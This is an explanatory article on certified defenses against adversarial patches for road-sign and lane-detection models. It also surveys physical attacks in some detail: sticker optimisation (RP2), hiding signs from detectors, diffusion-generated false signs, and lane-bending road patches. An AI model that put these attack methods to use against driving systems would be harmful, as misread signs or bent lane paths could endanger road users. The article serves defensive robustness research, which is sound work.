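# Certified defenses against adversarial patches on road signs and in road scenes

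## What a certificate against an adversarial patch guarantees

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, often a printed sticker in the scene, whose pattern makes a computer vision model misread the image. A certified defense is a way of building or running the model that comes with a mathematical proof that no patch of a stated size can change the output on a given image. The first certified defense against patches appeared in late 2019. Most of the work since then concerns image classification, which gives a whole image one label.

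A vision model may output "speed limit 45" for a stop sign with a printed sticker on it, even though a human driver would still see a stop sign. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers have produced this error with stickers on a stop sign. A certified defense has to rule out such an error in advance, for every pattern an attacker could print and every spot where the sticker could go.

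### Sign reading in a driving system

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Current systems use a neural network, which computes a score for every label on the list ("stop", "yield", "speed limit 30" and so on) and outputs the label with the highest score. Engineers fit the network's parameters to thousands of labelled photographs rather than writing the scoring rules by hand. An ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer, so it returns a label even for a stop sign with a strange sticker on it.

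In a car, the classifier is one part of a longer chain. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use windshield cameras to read signs. Some sign readers find and label signs in a single step. Others use two stages, such as the system that Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built for a small in-vehicle computer. Its detector draws boxes around candidate signs without deciding what they are. The software crops the image to each box plus some margin, and a separate classifier sorts the crop into one of 41 categories. The system then steadies the label by taking a vote over the five most recent classifications of the same sign. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) describes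 a similar two-stage system, with 35 sign classes in the second stage.

The label matters because later parts of the driving system act on it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested a pipeline in which a tracker follows the detected stop sign from frame to frame, a planner works out the vehicle's path and speed, and a controller carries out the plan. In a more recent design, described in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025), a recognized stop sign instead becomes a short text message to the language model that drives the car.

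A certificate for the classifier covers only the step from crop to label. If the sticker causes the detector to miss the sign, the classifier never receives a crop, so the certificate offers no protection.

### The threat model

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker can do, which security researchers call the threat model. Write x for the clean image and P for a region of it, that is, a set of pixels. The attacked image x′ must equal x at every pixel outside P. Inside P, the attacker may set each pixel to any color at all. The attacker also picks P, but only from an allowed set R, such as all squares of a certain size at all positions in the image. The images within the attacker's reach are then

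A(x) = { x′ : for some region P in R, x′ equals x at every pixel outside P }.

Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write the same operation as x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ. Here p is a grid with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere, δ is the attacker's pattern, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term keeps the original scene outside the patch, and the second puts the pattern inside it.

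For the stop sign, suppose the crop measures 32 by 32 pixels and the sticker covers a 5 by 5 square, about 2.4% of the area. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses these dimensions in one of its experiments. The square fits into the crop at 28 × 28 = 784 positions. At each position, the attacker controls 25 pixels with three color values each. Each value has 256 levels, so there are 256⁷⁵ possible patterns, a number with 181 digits. Nobody can try them all, so a guarantee over all of A(x) has to come from an argument about how the model works.

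The attacker may leave some pixels inside P unchanged, so a proof for squares also covers round or ragged stickers that fit inside the square, as well as the case of no sticker. The proof does not cover a larger sticker, or a second one elsewhere on the sign, unless the defender included such regions in R. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense, including the network's parameters, so the guarantee does not depend on keeping the defense secret.

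Much of the research on attacks against image models uses a different threat model, in which the attacker may alter every pixel but only slightly. In *SoK*, a survey of certified defenses, Li, Xie and Li (2020) require the altered image x′ to lie within a distance ε of the original x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a common measure of distance, no color value may change by more than ε. Such changes can be too faint for a person to notice and still flip the label, but they are hard to produce at a junction with materials a person can carry. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) consider whole-image changes unrealistic as a model of physical attacks, because someone with stickers or paint alters one object that fills only part of the picture, though the change there can be drastic. White paper over red paint, for example, changes two of the three color values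 by most of their range, far more than a small ε allows. A proof of robustness under either threat model therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

### Why tests against known attacks were not enough

The obvious way to judge a defense is to attack it and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A defense supported only by such tests is an empirical defense. By 2018 there were at least two empirical defenses against patches. Both process the image before it reaches the classifier, and both had good results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) documents a version with 1,000 object categories, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

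Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) observed in *Local Gradients Smoothing* that adversarial patterns change sharply from one pixel to the next. Their method measures this sharpness in overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and darkens the sharpest areas. Patches on about 2% of the image cut the accuracy of Inception v3, a widely used classifier, from 75.6% to 11.0%. With the defense, accuracy under the same attack was 70.9%. The other method, digital watermarking (Hayes, 2018, *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*), searches for a dense cluster of pixels to which the classification is unusually sensitive and masks that cluster.

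Chiang and colleagues repeated these tests and mostly reproduced the published figures. They then let the attacker take the defense into account. An attacker who knows a network designs a patch by computing how a small change in each patch pixel would affect the scores, nudging the pixels in the harmful direction, and repeating this many times. The ordinary attack leaves the defense's pre-processing out of this computation. Against local gradients smoothing, Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing step. Digital watermarking contains an operation with no usable derivative, so they applied the real operation to the image but computed the direction of each nudge as if the operation left the image unchanged. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation, and Naseer and colleagues had reported that their own defense resisted it better than any rival.

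Chiang and colleagues measured the following accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures, for square patches of three sizes:

| Defense | Attack | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 pixels | 60 × 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | ordinary | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradients smoothing | designed against the defense | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | ordinary | 56% | 49% | 45% |
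| Digital watermarking | designed against the defense | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The attacker in these experiments could place patches only in the corners of the image, which is a weaker version of the threat model. With local gradients smoothing, the remaining accuracy is close to what Naseer and colleagues had found for Inception v3 with no defense (11%, 3% and 1% at the three sizes), although they used a different attack. Digital watermarking also reduced accuracy on clean images, by 22.8 percentage points in Naseer and colleagues' measurements. The most influential region of a clean image tends to be the object itself, which the defense then masks.

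Some empirical defenses may well be sound despite these two failures, but nobody could have predicted the failures from the first round of tests. Accuracy under one attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, and the test does not measure the gap between them. For local gradients smoothing, the gap turned out to be more than 60 points. Chiang and colleagues therefore looked for a lower bound, and built the first certified patch defense with interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each unit of the network could take. In 2026, Saxena and colleagues still described empirical defenses as "routinely broken" by attackers who adapt to them.

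### Certificates and certified accuracy

D is the defended model, and y is the true label of the image x. A certificate for x is a proof that D(x′) = D(x) for every x′ in A(x). Some defenses instead guarantee only a warning when a patch has caused a wrong label. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images for which D(x) = y. Certified accuracy is the share of all these test images for which D(x) = y and a certificate exists, so it can never exceed clean accuracy.

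The measure has to include correctness because stability alone is easy to achieve. A model that outputs "stop" for every picture has a certificate on every picture, since no sticker can change its output, but its certified accuracy is only the proportion of stop signs in the test set.

Suppose a defended model classifies 90 out of 100 photographs of signs correctly, and 60 of those 90 also have a certificate. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its certified accuracy is 60%. If the photograph of the stop sign from the junction is among the 60, no sticker within the threat model could have made the model classify it as a speed limit, whatever the sticker's pattern or position in the crop, and even if it came from an attack method that hasn't been invented yet.

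Of the other 40 photographs, the model misreads 10 with no sticker present, so these count as failures whatever the attacker does. It reads the remaining 30 correctly, but the certification procedure has not settled whether some permitted sticker would change their labels. Accuracy against the best possible attacker is therefore between 60% and 90%. If someone runs an attack and finds working stickers for 12 of the 30, the upper limit drops to 78%, but the lower limit stays at 60% until somebody finds a better proof.

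An image without a certificate may still be safe from attack. According to Li and colleagues, a certificate may be missing because the image really is vulnerable or because the method of proof is too loose to show that it is safe. Loose methods are common because exact answers take a lot of computation. For small changes to the whole image, Li and colleagues note, deciding exactly whether an image is safe is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Practical procedures instead check a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

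The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under an actual attack varies a great deal between experiments. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) consists of 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. On that dataset, with 5 by 5 patches, one certified defense of Chiang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 33.9%, an accuracy under attack of 29.1%, measured on a sample of 400 images, and a certified accuracy of 24.9%. The gap is only about four points, but the model misclassifies about two thirds of clean images.

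Worst-case accuracy is less certain for road signs. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains more than 50,000 cropped photographs of German signs in 43 classes. On these signs, the best defended model of Saxena and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 93.7%, an accuracy of 85.7% under actual patches and a certified accuracy of 60.0%. Its worst-case accuracy therefore lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. The upper figure is probably an overestimate, because the attack tried only one random position per image and optimized the pattern against the undefended network. An attacker who targeted the defense itself might well reduce accuracy further, but no patch in the threat model could push it below 60.0% on these images.

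People also misread a certificate as a promise that the label will be right on the next sign a car meets. The certification procedure in *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) requires the true label, which a car on the road does not have. It also requires a clean image. If the sticker is already in the camera's picture, the system never sees the clean image and so cannot certify it. Some later defenses compute a run-time certificate on the image as received, but that certificate has a different and narrower meaning. Xiang and colleagues state explicitly that they do not aim to guarantee robustness or correctness for individual images in the wild.

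Certified accuracy is thus an estimate for new images, like any other test score. Saxena and colleagues computed their 60.0% on 2,000 test images, so chance alone gives it a margin of roughly two points either way. That margin applies only to new photographs from the same source. The share of certified images could be quite different for signs from another country, signs under snow, or crops that a detector has cut badly.

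## Sticker attacks on signs and road surfaces

Researchers usually justify certified patch defenses by citing a few physical attacks on driving systems. The survey slides by Xiang and colleagues show a mislabelled stop sign, a stop sign that a detector misses, and a lane that the software detects too far to the left.

Attacks on signs have one of three aims: to change the label a model gives a real sign, to hide a real sign so that the detector draws no box around it, or to create a false sign by making the detector draw a box around something that isn't one. Attacks on the road surface target the detection of lane lines, where the output is a curve rather than a label.

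### Changing the label of a real sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed that black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused two classifiers to label it as a speed limit sign. A pattern computed for a single photograph tends to fail on a road because the sign grows in the picture as the car approaches, the viewing angle and the light change, and the printer does not reproduce every color. The attacker also cannot control the background.

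Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, therefore searches for one pattern δ that works across many photographs xᵢ of the sign. It minimizes

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* ).

In the last term, f is the classifier, y\* is the label the attacker wants, and J measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. Because J is averaged over all the photographs, a pattern scores well only if it works from most viewpoints. Some photographs are real ones taken from different distances and angles, and others are synthetic variations in brightness, cropping and perspective. Tᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in photograph i. The mask M confines the pattern to the shape of the stickers. NPS, the non-printability score, grows when the pattern contains colors that a printer cannot produce, and the λ term keeps the change small.

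The position of the stickers matters as well. Eykholt and colleagues first computed a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that favored changing few pixels. The pixels that still changed showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then placed the mask over those areas and recomputed the pattern. One mask was shaped like graffiti of the words LOVE and HATE, and another resembled abstract art. The sign was 76 cm across, but the paper states neither the number of stickers nor their total area.

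Both classifiers were small, even for 2017, and the attacker knew all their parameters. LISA-CNN had three convolutional layers and classified 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, trained on the German benchmark with American stop signs in place of the German ones, was 95.7% accurate. In the lab test, the camera photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the drive-by test, a phone filmed the sign from a car that approached from about 250 feet away at no more than 20 miles per hour, and the classifier received every tenth frame. The percentages below are the shares of images that received the attacker's chosen label, which was speed limit 45 for LISA-CNN and speed limit 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

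| Pattern on the stop sign | Classifier | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | no test |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

A majority vote over several frames would not have helped much. If each frame independently had an 84.8% chance of getting the wrong label, a majority of five frames would be wrong about 97% of the time. Real frames are not independent because neighboring frames look alike, but the stickers worked over most of the approach.

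The margins were sometimes thin, however. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. Eykholt and colleagues had also cropped every image by hand to match the photographs used to design the pattern. When they cropped at random instead, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. The label was still wrong in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, which may be enough for an attacker.

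These rates describe networks that are now nine years old, but newer classifiers are also vulnerable to the same method. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used RP2 to make two printed horizontal bars that covered about 19% of a real "speed limit 35" sign. Four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, Swin-T and ViT-B/16) each classified photographs from four distances between 76 and 458 cm. They gave the right label in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 with the paper's proposed training method. Sixteen cases is a small sample, and the bars came from an attack on other, fixed models. An attacker who could compute the pattern on the deployed network would probably do better.

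*The Outline of Deception* (2025) moves the pattern to the edge of the sign, because drivers look at the digits and arrows in the middle. A segmentation model traces the sign to make a mask along its edge, and a second network fills the mask with a natural-looking texture. The attack worked on four recognition networks whose parameters the attacker knew. Further tests used other networks and printed samples at several distances and angles. A thin ring around the sign is awkward for a defender because any single square that contains the ring also contains the whole sign.

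Some attacks use light instead of stickers. *SwitchPatch* (2025) lists earlier attacks that used laser beams and projectors. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) displayed patterns in near-infrared light, which cameras pick up and people cannot see. The attacker could change the pattern remotely. They tested two signs and 12 models at up to 20 meters.

### Hiding a real sign

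Within months of the early sticker results, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) challenged them, reporting that two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still found stop signs carrying patterns designed for classifiers. Unlike a classifier, a detector searches a whole scene for objects of any size. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes per frame. The attack fails if even one of these boxes is still confidently labeled as a stop sign.

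The objection held for the patterns of the time, but Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) soon answered it in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* by adapting RP2 to the detector. Their new objective pushes the highest "stop" probability in any box below the detection threshold, which is 25% by default. They also simulated more changes in the sign's size and position, since the sign moves from cell to cell as the camera approaches.

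Two rectangular bars on a real stop sign caused YOLO v2 to miss the sign in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign caused misses in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. The same poster, made without using Faster R-CNN, hid the sign from that detector in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. The experiments covered distances up to about 30 feet (9 m) and left tests with moving vehicles to later work.

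Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, cite a braking distance of 20 meters for a car at 60 km/h on a dry road, so an attack with a range of nine meters may well take effect only after the car has recognized the sign and begun to brake. They aimed to hide signs at distances of 1 to 25 meters and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. Their method disturbs the network's internal features as well as its final output. It also places the sign in front of realistic backgrounds when computing the pattern, because detectors learn what usually surrounds a stop sign. Outdoors, their patterns succeeded more than 60% of the time against YOLO v3 and 78% against Faster R-CNN. Jia and Lu (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, later attacked a sign reader built on YOLO v5 and accounted for the changing position and quality of the video.

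An average over frames can overstate how well a hiding attack works. Wang and colleagues found that many commercial sign readers keep a detected sign in memory, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the reader could store the sign. An attack that makes the reader detect a false sign has to succeed at only one such moment.

### Making a false sign appear

An attacker can create a false traffic sign without altering a real one. *Rogue Signs* (2018) altered advertisements and harmless signs until a classifier labelled them as a chosen traffic sign, with success rates above 95% in both virtual and physical tests. Zhao and colleagues combined a pattern for long distances and a pattern for short distances in one print. People would probably notice most of these early designs because they tend to look like colored noise.

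*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents patterns that look more like street art or advertising. An attacker could put them on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. If a car on a motorway misreads one as a 5 km/h speed limit sign, it may brake hard in front of following traffic.

DiffSign starts from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. The prompt describes a traffic sign but replaces the features people rely on, for example by putting a painted ghost in place of the word "STOP". DiffSign then adjusts the initial noise and part of the model's text input to reduce a total loss L = Lₛ + λL_d. The detection loss L_d falls as YOLO v5's confidence score for the target sign rises. The similarity loss Lₛ uses CLIP, a model that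 scores how well a picture matches a text, to keep the picture close to the ghost part of the prompt. Because DiffSign never edits pixels directly, the result still looks like a picture.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack with each loss removed in turn. Without L_d, the stop-sign attack succeeded in only 0.9% of simulated scenes. Without L_s, it succeeded in 88.6%, slightly more than with both losses, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the picture, and people could then recognize the sign.

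For the outdoor tests, the patterns were printed as 60 by 60 cm posters and filmed from up to 30 meters away. YOLO v5 reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. The rate for the false stop sign was 85.4% in sunshine, 74.7% under clouds and 47.8% at night, while the rate for the false 5 km/h sign stayed above 96% in all three conditions.

The patterns also worked on detectors that were not used to design them. On a sunny day, YOLO v4 detected the false stop sign in 64% of frames, YOLO v11 in 81%, YOLO v3 in 94%, and Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and DETR in 98% to 100%. In a digital comparison, Ma and colleagues also tested a pattern by Zhao and colleagues. It succeeded in 98.6% of scenes against YOLO v3, the detector it was made for, but in at most 20.4% against seven others. Zhao and colleagues had reported success rates of up to 72% outdoors against detectors unknown to the attacker. The two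 tests used different scenes and mostly different detectors, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the 72% figure should not be read as a general rate.

Ma and colleagues also tested two production cars, one with a false 5 km/h sign and the other with a false "children crossing" sign. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the runs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already fooled one commercial sign reader with altered speed-limit signs. In a driving simulator, DiffSign's false stop sign caused the car to stop in all ten runs. The older patterns never did, because the detector recognized them too late.

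Ma and colleagues asked 121 participants whether these pictures contained a real sign of the target type. Of these, 21% thought so, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many people might still find the poster odd. In another test with 100 participants, removing the text from a stop sign reduced human recognition to 19%, while the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of images. Removing the octagonal shape affected the detector more (62%) and people less (35%). People seem to rely mostly on the word, and the detector on shape and color.

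Empirical defenses designed to detect unnatural patches had trouble with these natural-looking pictures. One of them, NutNet, reduced the attack's success to 44%, but with NutNet in place the detector found only 4% of genuine signs. A false sign also falls outside the usual threat model of certified classification, because the attacker's pattern can fill almost the whole crop.

### Stickers and patches on the road

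A lane-centering system detects the lane lines in the camera picture, plans a path midway between them and steers along it. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on the lane detection of a Tesla Model S 75 running software version 2018.6.1. The team's access to the car's computer let them feed altered pictures into the vision software and read the result, but they treated the network in between as a black box.

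Researchers first tried to stop a Tesla from detecting a real lane line. Patches around the line did remove it from the car's display, but a driver would have noticed even the smallest version. They concluded that the lane detection was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

The second attack exploited the same tolerance for broken lines. When the team added three tiny squares to a camera image, the software reported a lane line with high confidence. They then glued small stickers to the ground at an intersection. The car, in Autosteer mode, followed the stickers as a continuation of its right-hand line and crossed into the oncoming lane. The white paper gives no sticker sizes or success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but gives little indication of how often it would work. Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the road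 around the car and, according to The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, that it was up to the driver to step in.

The stickers lay in a part of the intersection that had no lane lines. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked lane centering on roads with intact lines, where such systems are meant to operate. They assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the target, OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in over 80 car models. The attacker lays down a patch, 5.4 meters wide and 24 to 36 meters long, that looks like a dirty road repair. The dirt pattern uses only shades of gray, stays darker than the lane paint and changes at most half of the patch's pixels. Where the patch covers a lane line, the attacker redraws the line in its original position.

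In the cars that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering angle can change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, so a single wrong frame at 45 miles per hour moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimeters. The patch therefore has to work over many consecutive frames, and each steering error changes the next camera image. Sato and colleagues accounted for this with a simple model of the car's motion. For each candidate pattern, their software computes where the car would be after the last steering command, shifts and rotates a bird's-eye view of the road to match, and converts that view back into a camera image.

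They also needed a quantity that an optimizer could improve step by step, and the steering controller did not provide one. They used the slope of the planned path instead. If ρₜ(d) is the sideways position of the path at point d ahead of the car in frame t, the attack increases (or, for the other direction, decreases)

Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d),

the sum of the slopes over all frames and points. A second term limits the brightness of the dirt. The planned path then bends to one side, and the controller follows it.

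Sato and colleagues evaluated the patches on 40 ten-second clips of real driving, with one attack to the left and one to the right for each clip. An attack succeeded if it moved the car sideways by 0.735 meters on a highway or 0.285 meters on a local road, enough to leave the lane, within 2.5 seconds, the average driver's reaction time to a hazard. Depending on how faint the dirt was, 97.5% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, after an average of 0.89 to 0.90 seconds. In a separate comparison, patches 36 meters long succeeded in all cases and patches 12 meters long in 66%. False lines painted over the same areas succeeded in 54% and 2.5% of cases, respectively.

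These results came from synthesized camera pictures, so three further tests checked other parts of the attack:

- On a printed road at a scale of 1:12, with a real OpenPilot camera, a patch equivalent to 4.8 by 12 meters produced a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left. The computation had predicted 23.4 degrees. Without the patch, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right.
- In a driving simulator, with a patch 70 meters long, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions.
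- On a real Toyota Camry at 28 miles per hour, the team injected the false lane output directly into the software. The car hit cardboard obstacles beside its lane in all ten runs, and automatic emergency braking never triggered. In ten runs without the attack, it hit nothing.

No real car drove over a full-size printed patch, and OpenPilot was the only system tested. Each step of the attack worked when tested separately, which makes the whole attack plausible but does not measure its success on a road.

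The dirty patch is also hard to deploy. A version in eight pieces still succeeded in up to 93.8% of cases, and two people would need only 5 to 10 seconds per piece, but they would have to work in the middle of a traffic lane. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) considers drawn or stickered lines less effective than the dirty patch but a more severe vulnerability, because they are much easier to put down. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some patches cause errors that lead to unsafe driving, so it tests safety features by injecting errors of the published size into the network's output instead of using patches.

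### Dimensions of the attacks

| Attack | Aim | Surface | Approximate area | Pieces | Attacker's knowledge | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | change the label | stop sign, 76 cm | not stated | several, no count given | full | lab photographs, drive-by video |
| *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* | change the label | speed-limit sign | 19% of the sign | 2 bars | other models only | photographs from 4 distances |
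| Eykholt and colleagues, bars | hide the sign | stop sign | not stated | 2 bars | full | indoor and outdoor video |
| Ma and colleagues | false sign | poster | 0.36 m² | 1 | full for YOLO v5, none for other detectors and the cars | outdoor video, two production cars, simulator |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | false lane line | intersection | not stated; under 5 m long | a few small stickers | network's outputs, not its parameters | real car |
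| Sato and colleagues | bend the detected lane | traffic lane | 130 to 194 m² | 1, or 8 in another version | full | synthesized video, 1:12 model, simulator, injected errors in a real car |

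## Voting over image fragments

In an ordinary network, a small patch can influence almost every step of the computation. A typical network turns the picture into a grid of internal features, scores every label at each grid point and averages the scores. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, each receptive field measures 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the usual 224-by-224 input, so a sticker on a stop sign falls within most of them. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attack raised the share of grid points that favored a wrong label from 15% to 56%, and the network misclassified 99% of the images.

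Voting defenses limit a patch's influence by classifying many small fragments of the image separately and outputting the most common label. A patch overlaps a limited number of fragments, so the vote counts show whether those fragments could change the result. The first certified defense against patches instead applied interval bound propagation to an ordinary network.

### Interval bound propagation

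Chiang and colleagues fix one position for the patch and ask what range of values each unit of the network could take. With color values scaled from 0 to 1, every value inside the patch could be anything in that range, and every value outside it is known exactly. A network layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, Wx + b. If the inputs have ranges with midpoints μ and half-widths r, the ranges of the sums have

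midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Most networks then apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because this function never decreases, it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each range. If the lowest possible score for "stop" in the last layer is at least as high as the highest possible score for every other label, no pattern at this position can change the label. A certificate requires the same result at every position, which means 784 computations for a 5 by 5 patch in a 32 by 32 image.

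These ranges always contain the true values, but they can be far too wide. Suppose two units copy the same patch pixel, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Since the half-widths add and never cancel, the excess tends to grow from layer to layer. Large images make the problem worse. A 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image has 3,072 free color values instead of 75, the network usually has more layers, and there are 37,249 positions to check.

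Chiang and colleagues partly compensated for this by training the network to keep its worst-case scores in the right order. Training on every patch position would have taken almost 15 days for their largest network, so they trained on a few positions at a time and checked all of them only at the end. On CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches, this network had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of 47.8%, compared with about 89% clean accuracy for the same architecture with ordinary training. Chiang and colleagues described the defense as "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

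### Derandomized smoothing

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a proof that does not depend on the network's internals. The method makes w copies of an image w pixels wide. Each copy keeps one column, s pixels wide, and blanks out the rest. Each column starts at a different horizontal position, and a column that runs past the right edge continues at the left edge. A network trained on such mostly blank images classifies each copy, and the label with the most votes becomes the output. Ties go to the label listed first.

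Now suppose that a patch m pixels wide begins at pixel i. A column that begins at x covers the pixels from x to x + s − 1, so it touches the patch only if x lies between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1. That gives m + s − 1 columns. All other copies are identical with and without the patch, so their votes stay the same. In the worst case, each affected column takes one vote away from the winner and gives one to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. If n(c) is the number of votes for the winning label c, no patch can change the output as long as

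n(c) ≥ n(c′) + 2(m + s − 1) for every other label c′.

For rivals that come before c in the list, the lead has to be one vote larger, because they would win a tie.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, used images 224 pixels wide, columns of 19 pixels and patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. Such a patch can affect 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 votes, so the winner needs a lead of 100. Here are two invented stop-sign images, with "stop" first in the list of labels:

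| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "stop" | 150 | 140 |
| Votes for "speed limit 45" | 40 | 50 |
| Votes for all other labels | 34 | 34 |
| Lead | 110 | 90 |
| "Stop" in the worst case | 100 | 90 |
| "Speed limit 45" in the worst case | 90 | 100 |
| Certificate | yes | no |

The method classifies both images correctly, but only image A has a certificate. An attacker could change image B's label only if, at some patch position, nearly all of the 50 affected columns voted for "stop" and a pattern could change nearly all of those votes to "speed limit 45". If only two labels receive votes, the winner needs 162 of the 224 votes, or 72%, for a certificate.

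The condition does not depend on the patch's height, so image A is also safe from a strip 32 pixels wide that runs from top to bottom. Wide patches are harder to certify against because they affect more votes. On CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, Levine and Feizi had the best results with columns 4 pixels wide. A 5 by 5 patch then affects 8 of the 32 votes, and the winner needs a lead of 16. A patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high has a smaller area but affects 27 votes, and no label can lead by 54 when there are only 32 votes. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, measured certified accuracies close to 0% for patches of 24 by 1 and 12 by 2 pixels, so they do not regard column voting as a general patch defense. Horizontal bars like those in the attack on the "speed limit 35" sign are also wide and short. Voting over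 rows would work against them but would fail against tall, narrow stickers.

The fragments can also be square blocks of s by s pixels, one for each position in the image. A patch overlaps m + s − 1 block positions horizontally and as many vertically, so it can affect (m + s − 1)² votes, and the winner needs a lead of 2(m + s − 1)². With 11 by 11 blocks on a CIFAR-10 image, a 5 by 5 patch can affect 225 of 1,024 votes, or 22%. With columns 4 pixels wide, which contain about the same number of pixels as the blocks, it can affect 25%.

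Levine and Feizi still certified more images with columns than with blocks. The difference was small on CIFAR-10 but larger on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the best column setting certified 53% of validation images and the best block setting 44%. On MNIST, the network classified columns more accurately than blocks of about the same area, perhaps because a column runs through the full height of the digit. Columns also need only 32 runs of the network per CIFAR-10 image, while blocks need 1,024.

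The counting argument also holds for other shapes. Li, Zhang and Xie proved in *ViP* that, for any set of fragments and any set of attacks, a lead of more than 2k votes is enough if the attacker can change at most k votes. Two separate patches, each 32 pixels wide, could affect 100 of the 224 columns in the example above. The winner would then need a lead of more than 200 votes, which few images are likely to reach.

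### Counting every fragment instead of sampling

The method's name refers to randomized smoothing, an older family of defenses that classify many random variations of an image. Levine and Feizi had previously built one against attackers who change a few scattered pixels. It kept a random selection of pixels and blanked out the rest. If 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image remain, there are about 4 × 10⁷³ possible selections. That is too many to classify, so the defense must estimate the vote shares from a sample.

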